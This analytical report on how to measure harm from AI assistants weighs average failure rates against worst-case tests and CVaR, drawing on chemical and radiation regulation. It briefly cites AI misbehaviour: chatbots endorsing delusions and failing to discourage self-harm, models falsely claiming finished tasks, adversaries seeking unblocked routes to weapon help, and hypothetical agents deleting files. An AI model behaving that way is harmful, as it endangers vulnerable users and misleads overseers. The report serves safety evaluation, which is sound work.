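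A study can show what a chatbot causes only if it randomly assigns participants to use the chatbot or not. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell in the control condition, probably because of the repeated daily design. Without the control condition, all of the improvement would have appeared to come from the chatbot. Loneliness was still lower with the chatbot than in the control condition on most days, so the chatbot had some benefit.

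In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI, and checked every day that they had done so. Random assignment can separate the chatbot's effect from the reasons people seek one out. The researchers also examined whether lonely people and those with mental health problems were more susceptible to the chatbot's social effects.

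Evidence about teenagers is thinner. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a mean age of 40, and older participants tended to be more dependent by the end, so the results may not carry over to 14-year-olds. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey in which two thirds of American teenagers had used chatbots, and they outline a study of 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression. Researchers would track chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, count new depressive episodes, and adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, friendships and social media use. Teenagers prone to depression might still seek out chatbots for reasons the adjustments miss, and the chatbot would change during the year.

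### Long conversations

A person's cumulative exposure also matters because earlier messages can change later replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this with real chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave models up to 20 messages of a conversation at a time and had them write the next reply. Another model judged each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

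The researchers then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Every extra 100 messages also raised delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. A test that uses only new conversations would therefore understate the risk to people who stay in one long conversation.

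These rates do not apply to ordinary users. The histories came from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which recruited, partly through a support organisation, people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Such a sample can show how a model behaves once someone is in trouble, but estimating how many users get there would require data on users in general.

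Moore and colleagues also chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o, run again on these excerpts, showed delusion-linked behaviour in 50.3 per cent of cases, compared with 86.2 per cent for the original replies, most of which it had written. Much of that fall probably comes from choosing the worst examples and then sampling again, so a new model that scores below the original replies has not necessarily improved. The new GPT-4o replies are a fairer baseline. Against them, GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6 per cent is a large improvement, but later models were not better on every measure.

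### Simulated vulnerable users

Developers can't ethically expose people in crisis to an untested model, so researchers use AI models to simulate these people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 characters had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

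The chatbots behaved worst with characters who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The chatbots' behaviour also became more concerning as conversations continued. A psychologically healthy character with the same six aims got significantly safer replies. Because the researchers assigned the vulnerabilities, this difference shows that vulnerability changes what the chatbot writes, and it can't come from vulnerable people choosing to use chatbots more. However, a simulation cannot show how the replies would affect a person.

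An average over the characters would have described Claude Sonnet 4.5 well, because it was consistently safe, and Grok 3 and Grok 4 well, because they were concerning with almost everyone. It would have described GPT-5 badly, because its behaviour depended heavily on the character. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but a newer model's behaviour could also vary between users.

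The simulated users tried to provoke failures, so the scores are closer to a worst case than to failure rates in real use. The automated judge matched individual clinicians only moderately (a correlation of 0.49), although the clinicians matched each other slightly less well (0.41). Simulated users are also hard to make realistic. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which proposes a similar test with ten characters, acknowledges that ten can't represent everyone who seeks support, and that a model may not capture the shame of someone asking for help. Users who hide what is wrong may be the hardest for a chatbot to protect, and simulated users with clear briefs are likely to under-represent them.

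### Share of views and share of people

Social media platforms face the same choice of denominator. Pinterest, for example, estimates daily the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Suppose 1 in 1,000 views on a platform is of such a post, and every user sees 2,000 posts a week. If the bad posts are spread at random, 86 per cent of users see at least one a week. If recommendations send them all to 1 per cent of users, those users see 200 each a week.

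The company would report 0.1 per cent in both cases. If people were surveyed about whether they had seen such a post that week, 86 per cent would say yes in one case and 1 per cent in the other, but the survey would miss the 200 posts a week unless it also asked how many they had seen. A survey could also give a higher figure than the company's because people count posts that upset them but break no rule, or that arrive in private messages. Adding up each person's views of such posts over several weeks would show directly how concentrated they are, and a developer of an AI assistant could do the same with harmful replies.

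### What to report alongside the mean

The developer should also report high percentiles of each person's cumulative exposure to harmful replies, along with percentiles of messages sent and conversation length. Weekly percentiles of harmful replies would be useless for the hypothetical assistant. Whether the 10,000 harmful replies are spread evenly or confined to 1 per cent of users, at least 99.9 per cent of users receive none in a given week, so the 99th percentile is zero in both cases. Over a year, the 99.5th percentile is one harmful reply if they are spread evenly and five if they are concentrated.

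To find the people most exposed, the developer has to link conversations from the same person, which raises privacy concerns. Phang and colleagues linked them through internal identifiers but stored only the classifiers' labels, not the text. That seems a reasonable compromise, although labels describing someone's mental state are sensitive too.

The developer should name the subgroups before looking at the results, because with many subgroups, some will probably appear to differ by chance. The developer may not know a user's age or health, so it will have to infer who belongs to some subgroups, and the report should explain how this was done.

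Each subgroup also needs its own sample size. Suppose teenagers send 1 per cent of the assistant's messages and receive harmful replies ten times as often as average. A random sample of 1 million messages would include about 10,000 from teenagers. Only one harmful reply to those messages would be expected, and there would be a 37 per cent chance of finding none. If none appeared, the rate for teenagers could still be as high as 300 per million by the rule of three, which is 30 times the overall average. The developer would need about 100,000 messages from teenagers to expect ten harmful replies.

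The number of people matters as well as the number of messages, because one person's messages resemble each other. If n messages come equally from people who each contribute m, and the correlation between messages from the same person is ρ, the effective sample size is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The histories in *DelusionEval* contain 12,591 messages from 18 people, an average of about 700 each. If each person contributed equally and the correlation between messages from the same person were only 0.05, the full set would provide about as much information as 350 independent messages. Moore and colleagues allowed for this in one comparison by resampling whole participants as well as conversations. A developer that reports the 12,591 messages but not the 18 people makes the estimate for its most exposed users look much more certain than it is.

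## Deciding whether an average can replace the worst case

Even a developer that knows how its model fails on average, for the most exposed people and in the worst case still has to choose which result should decide the release. For any one kind of harm, the average is enough if all of these conditions hold:

- The harm is proportional to exposure, so twice the exposure does twice the harm.
- Failures happen independently of each other.
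- The people affected can bear the largest plausible loss and recover from it.
- Nobody chooses the inputs in order to cause harm.
- The decision is about total harm, not about how much risk one person may face.

A wrong opening time for a restaurant meets every condition. If the hypothetical assistant gives a wrong time in one of every 10,000 of its billion weekly messages, it causes at most 100,000 wasted trips a week, each taking about an hour, and no attacker gains anything. The developer can weigh that total against the assistant's benefits, and a worst-case test would add nothing. But the same model might also help someone make a weapon, and that harm fails most of the conditions. A developer therefore has to choose a measure for each kind of harm.

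### Harm that is not proportional to exposure

Suppose half of an assistant's users spend no time on it and half spend 4 hours a day, so the average is 2 hours. If harm begins above 3 hours, a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the assistant harms nobody, even though it harms half of its users.

The average can also mislead without a threshold. If harm grows with the square of the hours, a person at 2 hours suffers 4 units, but these users suffer (0 + 16) ÷ 2, or 8 units on average. For any smooth curve h, the gap is roughly

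Average harm ≈ h(μ) + ½ × h″(μ) × σ²

where μ is the average exposure, σ² is its variance, and h″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Here h″ is 2 and σ² is 4, so the correction adds 4 units. It is negative when each extra hour does less harm than the one before, and average exposure then overstates the harm.

The mistake in both cases is to average the exposure before calculating the harm. A developer who knows everyone's hours and the curve can calculate each person's harm first and then average, which gives the right total. The hours are in the logs, but the curve is usually unknown, especially for the heaviest users.

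Harm across a population can be proportional to exposure even when harm to each person is not. National Academies' *Aggregation*, a chapter on combining the risks from several chemicals, points out that when people's thresholds for harm vary widely, the population's response to exposure can be almost a straight line. Suppose users are harmed only above their own thresholds, which are spread evenly between 0 and 10 hours. If everyone spends 2 hours, 20 per cent are harmed. If half spend 4 hours and half none, 40 per cent of the first half are harmed, which is again 20 per cent of everyone. But if thresholds are spread evenly between 3 and 5 hours, the first pattern harms nobody and the second harms a quarter of users.

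Thresholds also apply to a person's total exposure, which may come from several products. Toxicologists often divide each chemical's dose by its acceptable dose, add up the ratios for chemicals with the same effect, and try to keep the sum below 1. If the threshold for chatbot use were 3 hours a day, someone who spends 2 hours a day on each of two chatbots would have a sum of 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33, even though each company would see a user below the threshold.

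Food regulators deal with uneven exposure by setting two limits for many pesticides. The acceptable daily intake applies to average consumption over a lifetime, and the acute reference dose applies to consumption within a day or less. Suppose a pesticide's lifetime limit is 2 units a day and its acute limit is 5 units. A child who eats 7 units on Sunday and none on other days averages 1 unit a day, which is within the lifetime limit, but the Sunday dose exceeds the acute limit. A child who eats 3 units every day exceeds only the lifetime limit. An AI developer could likewise assess harm from a single night's use separately from harm that builds up over months.

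### Tiny harms across very large populations

Even where harm is proportional to exposure, the calculated total may be meaningless if nobody has measured harm at that level of exposure. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), which inform radiation rules in most countries, assume that the risk of cancer and inherited disease rises in proportion to dose, at about 5 per cent per sievert. If a billion people each received a millionth of a sievert, roughly what natural background radiation delivers in a few hours, the calculation would give 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.05, or 50 serious cases.

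ICRP advises against this calculation, although its own assumption seems to permit it. It considers adding up very low doses over long periods inappropriate, and says assessors should avoid calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses. The figure of 50 depends entirely on extending a line from much higher doses, and no study could detect 50 extra cases among a billion people. ICRP still recommends collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, for comparing ways of protecting people, and its follow-up report calls it a valuable tool for that purpose (ICRP, 2021).

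The warning does not apply to failures that a developer has counted. One serious failure per million messages means 1,000 failures in a billion messages, and somebody could find them in the logs. But suppose an assistant sends 50 million flattering replies a week, and the developer assumes that each does a millionth as much harm as a serious failure. The total harm would equal that of 50 serious failures, but those 50 failures would not be in the logs. The developer could still compare two versions of the model by how many flattering replies they send, because that comparison does not depend on the assumed ratio of harm.

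### Losses too large to bear

Suppose one assistant causes 10,000 minor harms a week, each worth 1 unit. A second assistant usually causes none, but about once in 1,000 weeks it causes one harm of 10 million units. Both average 10,000 units a week.

If each company has reserves of 1 million units, the first can pay for its harms out of ordinary income, but the second can cover only a tenth of the cost of its disaster. The second will also probably get no warning, because there is a 95 per cent chance that a year passes without a disaster.

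Long-run averages also assume that whoever suffers a loss is still there to enjoy later gains. An investment might grow by 10 per cent in 99 years out of 100 and lose everything in the other. Its expected growth is 0.99 × 1.10 − 1, or 8.9 per cent a year, but the chance that anything is left is 37 per cent after one century and 0.7 per cent after five. The expected value keeps rising only because a few lucky investors hold enormous sums. A good average does not help the investors who lost everything, or a society that has suffered a disaster it cannot reverse.

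*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that "mean performance is not a summary of the object of interest" for the worst losses from AI, which researchers have rarely observed and some people may be trying to cause. It cites nuclear regulators, who require several layers of protection rather than judging a plant by its expected outcomes. That contrast is a little overdrawn, since nuclear engineers also calculate how often accidents should happen, and the paper acknowledges that they quantify the remaining risk. But a plant must have the layers even if its calculated accident frequency is low.

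Some rare events are bearable even when they cost a lot. Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long replies, which are expensive but rarely show up in average-case tests. If one reply in 10,000 cost 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, it would double the developer's computing bill, and a test of 1,000 replies would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A developer can usually survive a doubled bill, so average cost is the right measure here, but calculating it requires an estimate of the tail.

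### Failures that happen together

At one serious failure per million messages, about 1,000 of the assistant's 10 million users experience one each week. If failures are independent, the number almost always stays between 900 and 1,100. If a single shared fault causes all of them, the average is the same, but in most weeks nobody has a failure, and in one week out of 10,000 all 10 million users do.

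Even a slight correlation makes a large difference. If each of N users has a probability p of a failure, and the correlation between any two users is ρ, then

Standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

With no correlation, the standard deviation is 32 failures a week, but a correlation of 0.001 raises it to about 3,200, more than three times the average. A bank that can investigate 2,000 bad payments a week would cope indefinitely without the correlation but run out of staff with it.

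AI systems are especially prone to failing in the same way in many places at once, because millions of people use the same model and an update can reach all of them within days. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting organised for the US National Science Foundation, compares one bad driver with a fleet of self-driving cars that all choose unsafe actions because of the same fault. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't all start making the same one at the same time.

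Correlation also matters for safeguards. Suppose a developer uses three filters, each of which misses one attack in 100. If they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. If they all rely on the same model and miss the same attacks, one in 100 gets through, and a developer who assumed independence has underestimated the rate by a factor of 10,000.

### Inputs that someone chooses

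If an assistant receives a billion messages a week and answers five of them with usable instructions for a biological weapon, its failure rate is one in 200 million. That rate would be excellent if the failures were wrong opening times, but these failures could lead to a disaster.

Measuring the average in deaths instead of messages would help. If each of the five recipients had a one in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a week, which no developer could call negligible. But nobody has data on that probability, so the decision would depend on a guess. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be half a death a week.

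Adversaries also change the average by responding to safeguards. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to get forbidden help and the developer blocks nine. If people had been finding them by accident, failures would fall by 90 per cent. Adversaries will look for the tenth, and if they find it, failures may not fall at all. Replaying last month's messages would show a 90 per cent improvement in both cases.

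In radiation protection, the ICRP separates accidents and malicious acts from the planned doses that its individual limits cover. It classes them as "potential exposures" and says designers should estimate how likely they are and add safeguards to match.

*NLG Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers test software that writes text, argues that performance evaluations can use a representative sample, while safety evaluations have to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including edge cases and attacks. This is right about attacks but too broad for safety as a whole. False claims to have finished a task are also a safety problem, and a random sample of conversations is a good way to measure them.

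### Separate limits for individuals and society

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets one limit on the risk to any individual and another on accidents that kill many people at once. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit on an individual's yearly risk of death at one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE generally regards a yearly risk below one in a million as insignificant. It also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

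Two hypothetical sites show why HSE needs both limits.

| Site | Accident | Yearly risk to each neighbour | Expected deaths a year | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical store near 1,000 people | Kills 50 of them, at random, once in 2,000 years | 1 in 40,000 | 0.025 | Societal |
| Gas valve beside one house | Kills the only resident once in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 0.0002 | Individual |

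A regulator that looked only at expected deaths would rate the store 125 times worse than the valve and might ignore the valve. But the person living beside the valve faces twice the risk that HSE allows.

HSE derived the 50-death limit from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk only just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a crush in a stadium, so AI developers can't simply use the same number. They could still set the same two kinds of limit, one on each person's yearly risk and another on how often a single failure may harm many people.

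HSE also gives an example of acting despite a very low average risk. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was one in 1.51 million, below the level that HSE treats as insignificant. But some landlords put their tenants at greater risk by skipping cheap safety checks, and HSE responded with firm enforcement. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of the population lived in such homes and suffered half of the deaths, their yearly risk would be about one in 30,000.

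Who benefits from a risk also matters. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them than for workers, and ICRP does not apply its dose limits to patients undergoing medical treatment. By the same reasoning, if a landlord uses an AI assistant to rank flat-hunters, the flat-hunters deserve a stricter limit than the landlord, however low the average across both groups.

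### The case for averages

Averages have advantages over worst-case tests. HSE acknowledges that strict individual limits often lead regulators to base decisions on worst-case scenarios "bearing little resemblance to reality". In its view, such decisions systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public, and can make safety measures cost far more than they are worth. Pessimistic assumptions also compound, so a model that fails a test combining several of them may be quite safe in ordinary use.

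Suppose a health assistant prevents 500 deaths a year by sending people to hospital in time, and causes 20 by reassuring people who should have gone. A determined tester could get it to give a fatal answer, so a rule banning every model that can give one would keep it from being released. The rule would prevent the 20 deaths but allow the 500 that the assistant would have prevented.

Worst-case tests are also poor at ranking common harms. With enough effort, testers could get GPT-5.4 to invent facts and to write hateful content, but they would learn little about which problem to fix first. Williams and colleagues measured how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs in real use. A developer with a limited budget needs figures like those and a judgement of how bad each failure is.

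Pessimistic assumptions also don't guarantee protection for the people who most need it. Coyle and colleagues criticize cautious single values in chemical regulation for this reason. The same problem arises in AI, because a test is a worst case only for the kind of harm its designers had in mind. Testing by ten security experts reflects a very pessimistic assumption about users' skill and persistence, but it doesn't show how the model treats a lonely 14-year-old.

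### Why stress tests are still necessary

These arguments are strong for common harms, and researchers who measure averages don't claim much more than that. Williams and colleagues, who developed Deployment Simulation at OpenAI, write that traditional evaluations "remain crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks". They present their method as a better way to estimate how often misbehaviour occurs and to find new kinds of it.

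A larger or better-chosen sample of old conversations may not be enough. A developer could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but this fails if a new ability creates a danger that never came up in old conversations. For example, if an assistant gains the power to make bank transfers, no earlier message will have asked it to make one, so replaying more old messages would not help.

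An average works well for the health assistant because each fatal answer kills one person and the developer can estimate the number of fatal answers. If the assistant's worst answer could help start an epidemic, the average would depend almost entirely on the probability of that happening, which nobody can measure.

The objection that worst-case tests block useful systems applies to using them for every harm. A developer can accept a measured rate of wrong answers about opening times, or even of bad medical advice, and still refuse to release a model that gives skilled attackers a working weapon.

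### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a measure between the average and the worst case. Investors use it to describe their losses in bad periods. For harm, CVaR at the 95 per cent level is the average harm in the worst 5 per cent of cases. At 0 per cent it equals the average, and it approaches the worst case as the level approaches 100 per cent.

The table compares three hypothetical models on the same 100 prompts.

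| Model | Harm | Mean | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit on every prompt | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 units on five prompts, none on the rest | 1 | 20 |
| C | 100 units on one prompt, none on the rest | 1 | 20 |

Unlike the mean, CVaR distinguishes A from B, but it gives B and C the same score because it averages over the worst 5 per cent. A developer still needs to know the maximum if 100 units would be unbearable and 20 would not.

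CVaR at 95 per cent also gives no more information than the mean when failures are very rare. If all the harm falls within the worst 5 per cent of cases, CVaR is the mean divided by 0.05, or 20 times the mean, so both measures rank models in the same order. For failures that occur once in a million messages, the CVaR level would have to be about 99.9999 per cent, and a test of 100 million messages would then have only 100 in the tail.

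Nobody has a good rule for choosing the level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one model that can operate at different CVaR levels, whereas earlier methods needed a separate model for each. It leaves open which level to use in a particular deployment, but suggests that later work could set it from data on people's behaviour or preferences. Until then, a developer could start from the number of people it wants to protect. For the hypothetical assistant, a level of 99 per cent across users would cover the 100,000 who fare worst.

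Calculating CVaR across people instead of messages also shows how concentrated the harm is. If the assistant sends 10,000 harmful replies a week to users picked at random, the worst-off 1 per cent receive an average of 1.1 each over a year. If all the replies go to the same 1 per cent of users, that group averages 5.2. The population average is 0.052 in both cases.

### SHARP and the evidence on tails

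Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored one reply to each prompt from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The researchers combined the four scores, h₁ to h₄, like this:

Risk = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

A reply that scores 0.5 on one measure and 0 on the other three has a risk of 0.69, and one that scores 0.5 on all four has a risk of 2.77. A single score close to 1 makes the risk very large. CVaR is the average risk on the worst 5 per cent of prompts, or about 45 prompts.

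The table shows seven of the models. The last column follows from multiplying CVaR by 0.05 and dividing by the mean.

| Model | Mean risk | CVaR at 95% | Share of total risk in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% |
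| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but their published figures for the 11 models don't support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the most similar means among the safer models, and their CVaRs differ by only 8 per cent, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. These two are the only models that change places when the ranking uses CVaR instead of the mean.

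gpt-oss-120b has a lower risk than DeepSeek-Chat on both the mean and CVaR, and the difference in CVaR could be due to chance. The researchers give the pair as an example of a decision that CVaR would reverse, but these results don't support that. A developer who accepted only models with a CVaR below 4 would choose five of the 11, and a limit of 0.6 on the mean would select the same five.

The last column shows that the safest model has more than half of its total risk in the worst 5 per cent of prompts, while the riskiest has about a fifth. If this pattern holds more widely, the average will describe a model's failures less well as models improve, because the remaining risk will be concentrated in a few bad cases.

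All of these numbers warrant caution. Abhishek and colleagues use the scores to rank replies, not to measure real harm, so a CVaR twice as high does not mean twice the damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the safest model and one of the judges, although removing it as a judge barely changed the ranking. A refusal can also earn a low risk score without helping anyone. And because each model answered each prompt only once, the study would miss a harmful reply that appears once in a hundred tries.

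*SHARP* is therefore useful for showing how to calculate CVaR, but it is weak evidence that the mean would have led anyone to choose the wrong model. Its prompts were deliberately sensitive, so failures were fairly common. The mean and CVaR could differ more on ordinary traffic, where most messages are harmless, but only if the tail level suits the failures being assessed.

### Matching the measure to the harm

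Most general-purpose systems can cause several of the harms below. A good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another, so a developer should set a limit for each before testing.

| Kind of harm | Example | Measure that should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Common, minor and reversible | Wrong opening times | Average rate multiplied by the number of messages |
| Harm that begins above a threshold | Many hours of use a day | Share of people above the threshold, counting all products |
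| Harm that falls mostly on a small group | Replies that support a delusion | Rate within the group, or CVaR across people |
| Risk to people who get no benefit | Applicants ranked by a landlord's assistant | Limit on each person's risk |
| Rare accidents with bearable losses | An agent deletes a company's files | Upper limit on the rate, multiplied by the cost of each accident |
| One fault that affects many users at once | A bad update to an assistant that makes payments | Limit on how often a failure of that size may happen |
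| Deliberate misuse with severe results | Help with a biological weapon | Worst-case test with skilled attackers |
| Irreversible disaster without an attacker | An agent disables a power grid | Worst-case test, with limits on tools and access |

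## Keeping the assessment valid when use changes

An assessment can be out of date a few months after release, even if the developer met its limit for every kind of harm at the time. ChatGPT is an early example of how quickly exposure can change. Zanotti and colleagues note that when it launched in November 2022, it ran on an existing language model that OpenAI had adjusted for conversation. But anyone could now use it for free, and a million people did so within five days.

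Exposure can change after an assessment in seven main ways:

- New users arrive, who may be younger, less experienced or more vulnerable than those the developer assessed.
- Existing users find new purposes.
- The developer adds tools or memory, so a mistake can become an action or carry over into later conversations.
- The developer updates the model, and its failure rates change.
- Users adapt, for example by relying on the model more and checking its work less.
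- Attackers learn what works.
- The developer publishes the weights and can no longer see or control how people use the model.

### How far the mix of uses has moved

The longest public record of use is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers ChatGPT messages on individual plans from July 2024 to September 2026. Each month, an AI classifier sorts a million messages from adults into categories. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) report the shares by category.

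| Kind of message | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |

An assessor who sampled messages in July 2024 would have tested a product that people used for work about half the time. By September 2026, two thirds of messages were unrelated to work, and the largest topic was practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, at 28.1 per cent.

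The smaller changes in the table are uncertain. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers used the same classifier instructions as Signals and put information seeking at 24 per cent in mid-2025, while the Signals figure for June 2025 is 18.3 per cent. That gap is larger than the whole rise in the table, and Search Engine Journal found no published explanation for it. The fall in writing is more certain because both sources show a large drop. OpenAI also excludes business accounts and its coding agent Codex, so work use may appear to fall partly because people moved their work to those products.

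A stable share can also change without warning. Information seeking made up between 10.7 and 12.1 per cent of work messages every month for two years, then rose to 13.9 per cent in August 2026 and 15.2 per cent in September.

Use of Claude has shifted too, though over a few months the proportions changed much more than the list of tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compares a million conversations in its chat product from February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent, and coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. In requests from other companies' software, the shares for automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled. But almost all the work tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one.

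### Recalculating a rate for a new mix

If only the proportions of different uses change, a developer can often update its estimate without new tests. Suppose an assistant causes 2 failures per million work messages and 10 per million other messages. With OpenAI's shares of work and other messages for July 2024, the overall rate is 0.516 × 2 + 0.484 × 10, or 5.9 per million. With the shares for September 2026, it is 7.4 per million, a rise of 26 per cent, even though the failure rate for each type of message is unchanged.

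Reweighting old results works only if the failure rate within each group stays the same. New users may ask riskier questions than earlier users in the same group did. Reweighting also fails for a use that nobody has tested, because the old results contain no failure rate for it. If 1 per cent of messages involve a new tool that fails once in 1,000 uses, that tool alone adds 10 failures per million messages and more than doubles the overall rate.

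### New tools and more delegation

New features can change what people do with a system within months. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8 per cent worldwide, and to more than 10 per cent in Brazil and Colombia, after the company released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

A new product can also bring its own mix of uses. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions with Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in May 2026. About half involved business operations or text, and few involved software, because developers mostly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

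People also supervise the same task less closely in some products than in others. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. Claude Code users also delegated more when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. A user has many chances to notice a mistake over 13 exchanges, so a developer can't assume that a failure rate measured in chat would lead to the same harm in an agent.

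The harm from each failure may also rise. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25 per cent. It based the estimate on freelance job postings, which are only a rough guide to how much damage a failure would do. But if damage rises with value, total harm will grow even if the failure rate and the number of tasks stay constant.

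Memory makes failures less independent. If an assistant saves a false statement about a user's health, that statement may affect every later conversation about medicine. A test that starts each conversation with an empty memory would miss this.

Model updates are easier to handle because the developer knows when they will happen and can replay recent conversations beforehand. The rates can still drift between updates, as Williams and colleagues found when they compared one model's weekly rates.

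### Users and attackers who learn

Individual users tend to increase their exposure over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50 per cent more messages a day than when they started and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The task figure is cumulative, so unlike the message figure it could not have fallen. If the failure rate per message stays the same, someone who goes from 100 messages a week to 150 meets 50 per cent more failures.

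Experienced users also seem to get more out of a model. Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after further adjustments. Practice may explain this, but early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. If practice is part of the reason, ordinary users will gradually bring out abilities that testers saw only with effort.

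Attackers have more reason to work out how to exploit a system when it has more users. Suppose a method of fraud costs $50,000 to develop, works on 1 user in 100, and earns $10 from each victim. With 100,000 users it would bring in $10,000, which is less than it cost to develop. With 10 million users it would bring in $1 million. A small deployment could therefore run for months without an attack that becomes likely after full release.

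### Testing more widely or restricting use

A developer can prepare for new uses by assessing the widest plausible range of them from the start. This is most practical for severe harms, because a worst-case test with skilled attackers does not depend on how many customers use the system for tutoring or coding. But a passing result can still become outdated. Wide testing is also expensive, and it may lead a developer to restrict a system because of uses that nobody takes up.

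The alternative is to restrict use to what the developer has assessed. Zanotti and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example. A developer could design a language model not to offer diagnoses, or a regulator could forbid its use for them, and neither would need to predict every way a diagnosis might go wrong. But some people would lose help that would have been good for them. Restrictions are also hard to enforce when other companies build products on the model, because the developer may see the requests but not how its customers use the replies.

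### Chemical rules for new uses

American and European chemical law both make such restrictions binding. In the United States, the EPA screens each new chemical using criteria such as production volume and likely workplace exposure. It then decides whether the manufacturer may sell the chemical freely or must meet conditions that limit exposure.

Such an order binds only the company that receives it, and another company could start making the same chemical for a riskier purpose. The Toxic Substances Control Act therefore allows EPA to issue a *significant new use rule*. Anyone who wants to make or process the chemical for a use named in the rule must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance, and since 2016 they have also had to wait for EPA's decision. To decide whether a new use is significant, EPA considers the expected volume, any change in the type or form of exposure, any increase in the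 size and duration of exposure, and how companies will make, distribute and dispose of the chemical.

EPA applies these rules only to uses that have not yet begun. Once companies have adopted a use, EPA has to control it by other means. An AI developer has a similar reason to decide early which new uses require an assessment, since withdrawing a feature is much harder once millions of people rely on it.

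The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, puts more of the duty on business customers. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a hazardous substance a year generally has to write exposure scenarios and send them to its customers with the safety data sheet. These scenarios describe the conditions under which each use is safe, such as ventilation, gloves or a maximum number of hours. A customer that uses the substance must keep to those conditions, ask the supplier to assess the customer's use, or stop using it. Otherwise the customer generally has to write its own safety report and notify the European Chemicals Agency, though there are exemptions, including for small quantities.

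The same division of work would suit AI models that companies sell to other businesses. A developer might assess a model for drafting letters to customers, and a bank that wanted to use it to approve loans would have to ask for a further assessment or do its own. But REACH's duties for these users apply to businesses and professionals, not consumers. A developer can't expect a consumer to write a safety report, so it has to build the restrictions into a consumer product or assess a wider range of uses.

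### Estimates that proved too low

In *Over-Exposed*, Denison, a scientist at the American advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, objects to letting exposure estimates decide which chemicals need attention. Denison points out that exposure data are a snapshot, which a new use can make outdated.

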